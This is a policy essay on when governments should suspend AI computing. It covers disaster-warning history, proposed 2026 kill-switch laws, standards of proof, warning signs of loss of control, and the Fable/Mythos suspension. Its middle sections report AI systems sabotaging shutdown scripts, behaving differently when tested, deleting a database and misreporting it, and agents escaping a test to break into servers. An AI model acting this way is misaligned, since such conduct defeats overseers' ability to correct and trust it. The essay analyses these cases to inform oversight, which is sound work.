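Nevado del Ruiz, a volcano in Colombia, began to show signs of activity in November 1984. On the night of 13 November 1985, an eruption melted ice near the summit and sent mudflows down the valleys. They buried the town of Armero, 45 kilometres away, and killed about 23,000 people.

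Officials had received warnings. In September a Red Cross commission recommended evacuating the area below a natural dam on the Lagunilla River, which runs past Armero. The provincial governor replied that there was no immediate risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *20,000 Feared Dead in Colombia Eruption*. Scientists completed a preliminary risk map on 7 October. But the US Geological Survey says that the information scientists gave officials was often contradictory and vague, and that the government considered the country's political instability more pressing.

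Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, reconstructs the year before the eruption and concludes that the government on the whole acted responsibly, but was unwilling to accept the economic or political damage from an early evacuation or a false alarm. The scientists had foreseen the hazard correctly but could not say when the eruption would come, so waiting for a more precise warning was "a calculated risk".

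Fear of a false alarm only partly explains why Armero was not evacuated. Voight also blames misjudgement, indecision and bureaucratic delays, and notes that officials were due to review Armero's emergency plan two days after the eruption. The National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991) finds that Armero's own officials never recognised the danger. People who don't believe in a threat will stay where they are whether or not they fear embarrassment. The fear probably mattered more to the national government, which had heard the warnings and would have had to pay for the evacuation.

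At Guadeloupe's cost per person, moving 23,000 people for several months would have cost about $107 million. The actual cost would have differed, because Colombia was poorer and officials would also have had to evacuate many people whom the mud did not reach. Still, the evacuation the government considered too expensive would have cost very little compared with the loss.

Three days after the 1985 disaster, Colombia's communications minister wrongly announced on national radio and television that the volcano had erupted again, and told people living along the rivers to leave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *False Alarm Spurs Fear of New Eruption*. The mistake was understandable when thousands had just died for lack of a warning. In June 1989 a new monitoring station detected rising seismic activity before an eruption that Eos describes as similar to the one in 1985. Officials evacuated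 people successfully and nobody died. Better instruments and procedures deserve much of the credit, so the success doesn't show that officials had simply become less afraid of false alarms.

### The swine flu that didn't spread

In 1976, swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and infected perhaps 200 others. Scientists thought the virus might be related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and American officials feared failing to respond to a real threat. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of about $135 million. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December because some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis.

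Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the US government in 1978, found that nobody had given Ford a probability. The experts they asked afterwards gave estimates from about 2% to 20%. David Mathews, the health secretary, told them that no politician could explain to voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to justify the money. David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, had argued in a memo that the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. Refusing would then have been dangerous for Ford, because the memo could leak.

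A 2% chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 might well have justified the $135 million budgeted for vaccinating Americans against swine flu in 1976, but David Sencer, the CDC director who had recommended the program, lost his job early in 1977. Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticized officials for deciding too much at once. Officials could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited for signs that the virus was spreading before injecting anyone, but they committed to both steps and set no point at which to reconsider. A government could similarly prepare to suspend computing without committing to give the order.

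### What voters reward

These cases suggest what officials fear, but can't show how voters usually behave. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared the president's party's share of the vote in each county with federal spending there on disaster preparedness and on disaster relief, adjusting for lasting differences between counties and for national changes between elections.

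Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 a person raised the party's share of the vote by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparation had no significant effect on votes, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Over the period, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation.

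There are several possible explanations for why voters did not reward spending on disaster preparation. Voters can't see how bad a flood would have been without the new defences, and the benefit may come after the president who funded them has left office. The delay is probably not the main reason, though, because voters gave no reward even for projects started and finished within a single term. The study's results gave more support to the explanation that voters respond to money they receive personally, since relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not.

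This is discouraging for a minister considering a suspension, because everyone would share the protection and the losses would fall on particular people and firms. But flood defences don't stop anyone from working, so the study can't show how voters would treat a minister who interrupted their lives for a false alarm. It also gives little support to the idea that voters reliably punish leaders for catastrophes. Disaster damage had no statistically significant effect on the vote, though the estimated effect was negative and about twice as large for damage in the year before an election. Earlier research by Achen and Bartels did find that voters punish governments for droughts and floods.

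### Arguments over shutdown powers in 2026

Politicians can't be blamed for failing to order a shutdown if they have no power to order one. That may be a reason to hesitate over creating the power, but there are better arguments for and against it.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act was proposed in July, and the Stop Rogue AI Act and the AI Emergency Button Act followed in September. The first two had support from both parties, but neither passed Congress quickly. The Kill Switch Act had stalled by 20 September, according to The Indian Express (2026). On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, ITPro reports. Eight days later, Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name.

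In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required AI companies to include a way to shut down their models. On 18 September 2026, after a summer of hacking incidents involving AI agents, he ordered a panel of experts to draft safety guidance and consider a kill switch. He blamed the federal government for failing to oversee AI. Asking a panel to study the idea let him respond to public concern without yet taking responsibility for a shutdown power.

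In *You're still going to be steamrolled*, Hale (2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The title comes from a warning that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. Under the cost-loss rule, this implies that a British shutdown would have very low containment effectiveness. The argument is strong if the dangerous system is running in Virginia, but weak if it is running in a British data centre or attacking British hospitals from one.

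Supporters of shutdown powers argue that people must be able to stop a system that may cause catastrophic damage. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that a kill switch would set a minimum emergency standard for every developer and give customers something they could check instead of relying on companies' assurances, though it wouldn't make AI safe by itself. Gary Barlet of Illumio, who warned about careless use of a kill switch, thinks clear rules could make businesses more willing to adopt AI.

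Opponents doubt that a kill switch would work. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI also runs on phones and laptops, and that officials would have to find all of it to shut it down. The Indian Express says that most experts consider kill switches impractical, though it cites no survey. It adds that hackers might seize the switch, that a sudden shutdown could expose power grids and banks to attack, and that groups of AI agents might learn to disable it. It suggests instead giving independent auditors access to AI systems while companies are still developing them.

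The risk that hackers could seize the switch is a serious objection to a central switch that can stop everything. It is a weaker objection to a legal power to order data-centre operators to act, because they could check where the order came from. Being unable to find every copy is also no reason to leave a known data centre running if stopping it would prevent enough harm.

A legal power can also change which mistake a minister fears more. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a clause put before the House of Commons on 16 June that would have allowed ministers to order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The minister would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. The clause would also have required regular reports on what might cause such emergencies, but no explanation when a minister considered a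 shutdown and decided against it. A minister would therefore have had to defend every false alarm in public but could have kept a narrow escape private. Ministers would have more equal reasons to fear both mistakes if they also had to record each decision against a shutdown, with the probability they were given at the time, for Parliament to examine later.

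## How strong the evidence must be

Lawmakers usually express a standard of proof in words rather than as a probability. They may require "reasonable grounds", proof that a claim is more likely than not, or a finding that something has already happened. Each standard implies an action threshold, even if nobody has calculated it. If that threshold is much higher than the probability at which suspending computing is justified, officials can have good reason to suspend it but no legal right to do so.

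### Turning a standard of proof into a threshold

In a civil lawsuit, the side making a claim usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a probability above 50%. This makes sense when wrongly accepting a claim is about as bad as wrongly rejecting it. In criminal trials, courts consider it much worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, so they demand proof beyond reasonable doubt. If that means a probability of 90%, one wrongful conviction is treated as being as bad as nine wrongful acquittals.

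The imbalance is reversed for a mass suspension. In the running example, a needless suspension costs $30 billion. Failing to order a useful one costs $1.47 trillion, which is the $1.5 trillion of harm it would have prevented minus the $30 billion cost of suspending. If officials had to show that the threat was more likely than not, they would have to leave the machines on at a probability of 49%, even though this would cost $705 billion more on average than suspending.

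The table shows how large the threatened loss would have to be for each standard to be the right one, if a suspension costs $30 billion and prevents half the loss. The percentages for the legal standards are rough because courts usually avoid giving any.

| Standard of proof | Approximate probability | Threatened loss for which it would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | $67 billion |
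| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | $80 billion |
| More likely than not | 50% | $120 billion |
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | $200 billion |
| Threshold in the running example | 2% | $3 trillion |

Even reasonable suspicion, which allows American police to stop someone briefly in the street, is far too strict for a $3 trillion threat.

Judges have sometimes reasoned in this way about temporary orders. In 1986 the American judge Richard Posner proposed a formula for deciding whether to grant an injunction before a trial. The judge should grant it if

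*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d,

where *P* is the probability that the person asking for it is in the right, *H*ₚ is the harm to that person from a wrong refusal, and *H*_d is the harm to the other side from a wrongly granted order. With $1.47 trillion for the first harm and $30 billion for the second, *P* has to be above 2%, exactly as in the cost-loss rule. But in 2008 the US Supreme Court held that people seeking such injunctions must show they are likely to succeed. A judge who applied that test to a suspension could block one that Posner's formula would support.

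The standard also affects what people do before any emergency. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard lawyer and economist, examined this effect for court rulings on liability in *Burden of Proof* (2012). Requiring strong evidence deters fewer people from doing harm, while accepting weak evidence leads people to avoid useful activities that might look suspicious, which Kaplow calls a chilling cost. He concludes that the best standard depends on the size of these two effects, and that the reasoning behind the "more likely than not" standard has almost nothing to do with them.

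AI companies would respond to the standard of evidence for a suspension much as people respond to the standard for a punishment, even though a suspension isn't one. If officials could stop a company's machines on weak evidence, the company would have a reason to keep records that could quickly clear it, but also a reason not to look too hard for signs of trouble.

### Warning signs of loss of control

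A law can combine a fairly strict standard of proof with a low threshold for the risk of catastrophe if officials only have to prove a warning sign. Suppose that one in twenty AI systems that hide their actions from monitors goes on to cause a catastrophe. If officials are 60% sure that a system has hidden its actions, the chance of catastrophe is at least 3%, which is enough to justify a suspension in the running example. They would have shown that the hiding was "more likely than not" without having to show that a catastrophe was likely.

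*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven signs to watch for. The paper, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapts a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. Analysts list in advance what an enemy would probably do first, then look for evidence of it.

| Sign | What investigators might see | What it leaves open |
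|---|---|---|
| Scheming: secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate | Missing or inconsistent records of reasoning; different behaviour in tests and in use | Whether the system has acted on any plan |
| Manipulation: exploiting people who are easy to influence | Different treatment of vulnerable users | Whether the system wants anything beyond their approval |
| Deception: creating false beliefs | False reports about its own actions | Whether it misled people as a strategy or made a confident mistake |
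| Self-preserving behaviour: avoiding shutdown or correction | A disabled shutdown script; hidden errors | Whether it could resist a shutdown outside a test |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections, permission requests or data transfers | Whether an AI or a human intruder is responsible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong aim in a new situation | Good results in training and harmful ones in use | Whether it is anything more than an ordinary malfunction |
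| Drift: gradual loss of safe behaviour | Slow changes in truthfulness or compliance; unrecorded changes to the model | When it became dangerous, and whether an update caused it |

Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the most useful sign when deciding whether to suspend computing, because it can show where a system is spreading. The other signs mostly concern a system's traits, and can be present in a system that has never left its data centre.

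Many of the recorded examples come from experiments. In one set of trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script 79 times out of 100 so that it could finish its task. Telling models more clearly that shutdown came first reduced the sabotage, but some models still resisted. The trials show that a model can resist being switched off, but editing a script in a test is much easier than keeping a data centre running against its owner's wishes. It isn't very reassuring when tests find no signs of resistance, either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly less often when they realised they were being tested.

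How much more often a sign appears in real threats than in harmless cases matters more than how alarming it looks. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of real threats and 20% of harmless cases, making it four times as common in real threats. If 1 in 1,000 cases is a real threat, seeing the sign raises the probability of one from 0.1% to only 0.4%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 1.6%, and a third to 6%.

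Officials could therefore cross a 2% threshold with three fairly weak signs, but only if the signs are independent, and these seven often aren't. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the operator that the data could not be recovered. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. Treating those labels as three separate pieces of evidence would greatly exaggerate the danger, because they all describe one episode.

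Their scale of warning levels has the same weakness. It runs from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for an emergency in which corrective measures no longer work. The description of level 4, "severe", includes strategic concealment, measurable harm, and three or more signs in a single case. The database deletion arguably meets all three conditions, although people contained the damage quickly. The description also mentions widespread incidents, and it is unclear whether every condition has to be met.

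The levels measure how common the signs are among AI systems in general, while a suspension depends on whether a particular system is loose now. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say which level the world has reached. They warn that by level 4 dangerous systems may already be in wide use, and that people may have too little time to act between detecting a problem and having to stop it. A government that waited until level 4 to prepare a suspension would probably be too late.

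### When nobody knows who is responsible

Strange network connections could be the work of an AI system, a criminal or a foreign government. In the RAND exercises, the players wanted opposite responses to a cyberattack by China and to one by a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues report that the players also considered the possibility of a terrorist attack, which they thought might call for a broad coalition that included China. The players did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second half, set a week later.

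They also wanted to know whether further attacks were coming. Being unsure made them favour more aggressive and preventive action, even if disruptive. This is sensible under the cost-loss rule, because possible further attacks increase the loss that a suspension could prevent.

Players raised the need to know the culprit in all four runs. Each run had different players, so the concern is unlikely to be peculiar to one group. Still, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and 11 of those were in the same run. Most of the others were analysts, who may care more about diagnosis than ministers would.

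How much officials need to know about the culprit depends on the measure. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that a foreign state is behind an attack, a 35% chance that criminals are, and a 25% chance that an AI system is. None of these is more likely than not, but if isolating four compromised data centres would stop the attack in every case, officials can do it without knowing who is responsible. If a wide suspension would stop only an AI system, they should count only the 25% chance that it would work, and subtract the harm from switching off their own defences while a foreign state is attacking. A law that made officials name the most likely culprit first would delay isolating the data centres and would not help much in deciding on a wide suspension.

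### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after determining that "a covered incident has occurred". The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

Most of the incidents on the list are closer to warning signs than to the disaster that this wording seems to require. An AI system causes a covered incident if it interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend also counts, as a "loss-of-control scenario". Only the remaining category requires great harm. It covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or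 does at least $100 million of economic damage.

The bill does not specify how sure the secretary must be. If "determines" means more likely than not, a secretary who was 30% sure that a model was evading its monitors could not act, however much damage the model might do. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a broader power to slow or stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", and does not mention an incident having occurred.

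The bill does include a lower standard, "evidence of a credible risk", but in a passage about the technical controls that the department should consider requiring. A company might therefore have to build a way to slow down its model in response to a credible risk, even though the government could not make the company use it until an incident had occurred.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its activity records, and notify users where possible. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

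Keeping the order in force during a challenge is reasonable, because a dangerous system could spread in the meantime. Treating silence as refusal is harder to justify. The company might wait a week and still not know what the secretary thought of its evidence, even though one technical detail it could have supplied might have shown the alarm to be false. The secretary would also have to check that the company had obeyed and report to Congress on the reasons for the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no end date for the order.

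All of this concerns individual AI companies. The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, and companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It gives the secretary no power over a data-centre owner who only houses the machines, so it would not authorise suspending computing on a mass scale. Its largest fine is $20 million for each day a company defies an order, which is only about a ninth of Anthropic's average daily revenue from July to September 2026, though the government could also go to court.

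### Would it have covered the July attack?

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill probably would not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour in a controlled environment), and the attack began in a test of OpenAI's models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this mismatch, and adds that the test used an unreleased model while the bill covers systems offered to third parties.

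A secretary could counter that the test ended when the agents escaped. They had left their test environment by the time they broke into Hugging Face, and a company's servers are not a controlled environment for someone else's experiment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, which would support that reply.

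People also disagreed about whether the models had done anything unintended. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Reason for its article *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that by most accounts a system "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI had told its models to find and exploit weaknesses, but it had not told them to exploit Hugging Face's. Whether that counts as obedience or loss of control depends on how broadly the instruction is read, and a secretary acting quickly would have to decide which it was.

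The revenue rule may create another gap. If "such technology" means a particular model, the developer of a model first sold in 2026 would not be covered for it until 2027 at the earliest, because the model earned nothing in 2025. The secretary could fix this, because the bill lets the department update the definitions of covered companies and technology. The bill does not let the department update the definition of an incident, so only Congress could change the exclusion for testing.

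Even without these gaps, the power would have been useless for the first nine days, because an order has to go to the company responsible and nobody knew which company that was until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. The bill would then have given OpenAI 15 days, until 4 August, to report the incident. OpenAI made it public on 21 July without any such law.

The copy of the bill on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why the bill fits the attack so badly. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) and other reports still present it as a response to the attack, and Reason reports concerns that it was a knee-jerk reaction. Lieu also gave Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for the bill, according to Nairametrics.

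There is a good reason to treat tests differently. Developers provoke dangerous behaviour in tests to find it before release, and they would test less if every bad result could lead to a shutdown order. Kaplow describes this kind of chilling effect. Excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment would avoid most of this effect. The rule would still cover an escape, as well as the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, which also happened during tests.

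Congress had not made that change by late November. The bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Broadband Breakfast still listed the testing exclusion among the bill's terms. Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended.

### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the best example so far of a government stopping an AI service on incomplete evidence. It concerned the possible misuse of two models, not a loss of control.

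Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

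The government's case is only partly known. Reuters saw Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and its report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026), describes a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg also saw the letter, and its report, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (The Straits Times), states that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts could be right if he named the danger without giving evidence for it. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's handling of vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust in it.

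Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It argues that recalling models on this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 security executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter.

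Verbal evidence is sometimes strong enough to act on. If a trusted expert telephones to report a serious danger, waiting for a written report could be a mistake, and a short stop might be justified even at a low probability. The harder question for the government is how much harm the order could prevent. Anthropic said that other publicly available models could find the same flaws, and its later tests supported this. If so, removing two models would have had a containment effectiveness close to zero, and even the strongest evidence about the bypass could not have justified it. Officials may have feared that the method would also unlock abilities that only Mythos had, which Anthropic denied.

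Anthropic had an obvious stake in its answer because it was preparing to sell shares. But a government laboratory could have run the same comparison, perhaps within a day, and that test would have been more useful than further argument about whether the safeguards were strong.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technologies, and an expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Other specialists objected that the export rules do not control remote use, which is how customers use such models. Anthropic complied anyway, so no court settled the question. A power designed for another purpose can evidently produce fast results when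 a company does not contest it, but a government could not count on forty data-centre operators to comply in the same way.

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls after a Commerce Department review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). General access to Fable resumed on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

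Most of the changes concerned safeguards and cooperation. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests in routine programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing for joint research. It doesn't say which of these, if any, the government demanded. It also says government researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which, if accurate, makes the original order harder to defend.

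The company began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score such bypasses. The proposed scale rates a bypass by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic points out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. A scale like this could help supply one for misuse, but it would be less help with a loss of control, where investigators may be unable to repeat the dangerous behaviour on demand and the system may interfere with their tests.

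### Acting first and continuing to investigate

Food and medicine regulators have for decades imposed temporary bans based on incomplete evidence. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country normally needs a scientific risk assessment before it restricts imports. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows the country to act provisionally on the information it has, but the country must look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

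Japan lost a case in 1999 because it had neglected those last two duties. It required exporters to test pest treatments separately on each variety of a fruit, such as apples, in case a treatment that worked on one variety failed on another. The WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan had not sought the information needed to decide whether variety mattered, and had not reviewed the rule within a reasonable time, which the body judged partly by how easy the information was to get. On that approach, a government that suspended computing could not wait two months to run a two-day test that would settle the matter.

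In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the European Union's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The EU had banned it for fear that resistant bacteria would pass to people, although its own scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk. The court held that governments may act before there is conclusive proof or the harm occurs, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk. Governments may also reject their advisers' conclusions if they give scientific reasons of comparable quality.

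This would exclude a suspension based on an anonymous rumour and allow one based on several independent signs, even if the probability of a threat was only a few per cent. It would also require officials to write down their reasons, and Lutnick's letter apparently gave only some of them. His order was to last "until further notice". The government investigated and lifted it within three weeks, but the letter did not require it to, and the AI Kill Switch Act contains no such duty either.

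A duty to investigate also lets officials judge when the evidence has become too weak to continue the suspension. Suppose they suspend computing at a probability of 8.3%, and each day of searching the stopped machines has a 50% chance of finding proof if the threat is real. After three days without proof, the probability falls to about 1.1%. If the threshold for continuing is still 2%, they should switch the machines back on. If the system hides its traces so well that each day has only a 20% chance of finding proof, the probability takes a week to fall below 2%.

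The antibiotic case was much slower. The EU required a review of the ban by the end of 2000, and Pfizer didn't get a judgment until September 2002, more than three years after the ban had taken full effect. A manufacturer can survive a wait that long, but a hospital can't go nearly that long without its records, so someone with the power to end a suspension would have to examine the evidence within days.

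## Whose warnings are believed

Officials will often first hear about a loose AI system from a source with a stake in how they respond, such as the company that built it or a competitor. How much they should believe the warning depends on how often that source would give the same warning if nothing were wrong.

### How much a warning should count

Officials can weigh a warning in the same way as a sign of loss of control, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose they put the chance of a real threat at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. When a warning arrives, they multiply the odds by

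P(warning if the threat is real) / P(warning if it isn't).

A source that warns in 80% of real cases and 20% of harmless ones is as informative as the sign in the earlier example. Its warning multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability from 1% to about 3.9%, above the 2% threshold. If a source would warn either way, officials should leave their estimate at 1%.

Silence is evidence too. If the 80/20 source could have warned and didn't, the probability falls from 1% to about 0.25%.

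Officials usually can't be sure what kind of source they have. Suppose a company is equally likely to be an honest source, which warns in 80% of real cases and 20% of harmless ones, or one that would warn regardless, for the publicity. It would then warn in 90% of real cases and 60% of harmless ones, so its warning multiplies the odds that the threat is real by only 1.5, compared with 4 for a source known to be honest. A plausible suspicion about motives can therefore remove most of a warning's value, even if nobody shows that the source is dishonest.

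Suppose two independent sources each warn in 80% of real cases and 20% of harmless ones. If both warn, the odds of a real threat are multiplied by 16, which raises the probability from 1% to about 14%. But if both have read the same activity log, a fault that misled one will probably mislead the other. If the second source only repeats the first, the probability stays at 3.9%, the same as after one warning. If the second sometimes catches the first one's mistakes, and confirms its warnings in 90% of real cases and 60% of harmless ones, the probability rises to 5.7%.

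Governments have mistaken one source for several, with serious consequences. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that several sources had described Iraqi mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Nearly all the information came from one informant, code-named Curveball, and a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that he had made it up. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was better documented, because Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own records and OpenAI traced it in separate ones.

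### What the people who warn may gain

A developer that admits losing control of a system risks lawsuits and lost sales, so it has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose it would warn officials in only 30% of real cases and 1% of harmless ones. If officials initially put the probability of a real threat at 1%, a warning would raise it to 23%, while silence would lower it only to 0.7%. Officials should therefore take such an admission very seriously, but a developer's silence should reassure them very little.

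Critics say developers also gain from frightening people. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that sceptics see the companies' talk of threats to humanity as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful. This criticism is stronger against general warnings than against admissions of specific incidents, because a company that believes AI may one day be catastrophic will say so whether or not a system has recently escaped. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins last summer, they described particular events and paused some of their tests. A sceptic could answer that a story about a skilled hacking model still advertises the model, but the victims could check whether the break-ins had happened.

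A warning from a departing employee may seem more trustworthy. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of gambling with people's lives, and denied that this was a marketing stunt. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and said he had nothing more to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI, which might benefit if Anthropic suffered, but he criticised both companies.

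Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, though he could still be wrong. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His warning was about where the industry was heading, so it should barely change an estimate of whether a particular system is loose now. Records of strange network traffic should have changed that estimate more.

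Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct. Hubinger still worked there, so he had something to lose by saying it. But people in the same company see much of the same evidence, so officials shouldn't count each of them as a separate witness. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that Coxon also claimed many executives tone down for the press what they say in private. If that is true, their public statements understate their fears rather than exaggerate them, as the marketing charge implies.

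A company gains if a competitor's machines stop, and it may exaggerate the danger without meaning to. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". But a rival may also be well placed to notice trouble. The company that runs Grok, for example, rents computing to Anthropic, so it could be among the first to see unusual activity on those machines. Officials should ask it for data on that activity but give little weight to its opinion.

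National agencies may have better evidence than anyone else but be unable to show it. In the June dispute over Fable and Mythos, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. Outsiders can't tell how often an agency's secret warnings are wrong, or whether two agencies rely on the same informant. A government could reduce this problem by letting a few engineers and judges with security clearance examine the evidence and say publicly whether they agree with the warning.

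Warnings from foreign governments are even harder to judge. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, the US treasury secretary said in November that any AI-based attack seen today came from Chinese models, and that America's best defence was to keep its own laboratories ahead. The first claim is false if taken literally, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, though Bessent may have meant only deliberate attacks. Chinese officials who heard him still have a reason to discount the next American warning about a Chinese model, even if that warning is accurate.

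An independent evaluator has less to gain from either answer, but it usually needs the developer's permission to examine a system and may want to be invited back. Its findings are more believable if it can publish them without the developer's consent. In the Fable case, the public learned from Anthropic's own statement that government researchers had judged the safeguards favourably.

Officials should apply the same reasoning to anyone who attacks a warning. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on judging risks in public, points out that people with interests at stake may attack the character and motives of those who warn, and that disrespecting messengers because their message is unwelcome is a danger sign. A cloud company that would lose billions in a suspension might deny the threat whether or not it was real, in which case officials could learn nothing from its denial.

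### Why people keep warnings to themselves

All of this assumes that somebody gives a warning. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024, *Crying wolf*) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens.

In one study, participants imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Half would have to give the warning under their own names, and half could stay anonymous. The researchers told both groups that decision-makers would take them seriously. The table shows the results of this study and three others.

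| Participants | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 397 Americans | Public or anonymous warning about the virus | Willingness to warn, out of 7: 4.56 in public, 5.25 anonymously |
| 539 Americans | 1% chance of a storm killing 100 million people, or 99% chance of one killing 1 million | Willingness to pay a quarter of a month's income for anonymity: 3.67 for the unlikely storm, 3.24 for the likely one |
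| 498 elected local policymakers in the US | 1% chance of their municipality losing $100 million, or 99% chance of it losing $1 million | More preference for anonymity with the unlikely loss, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale |
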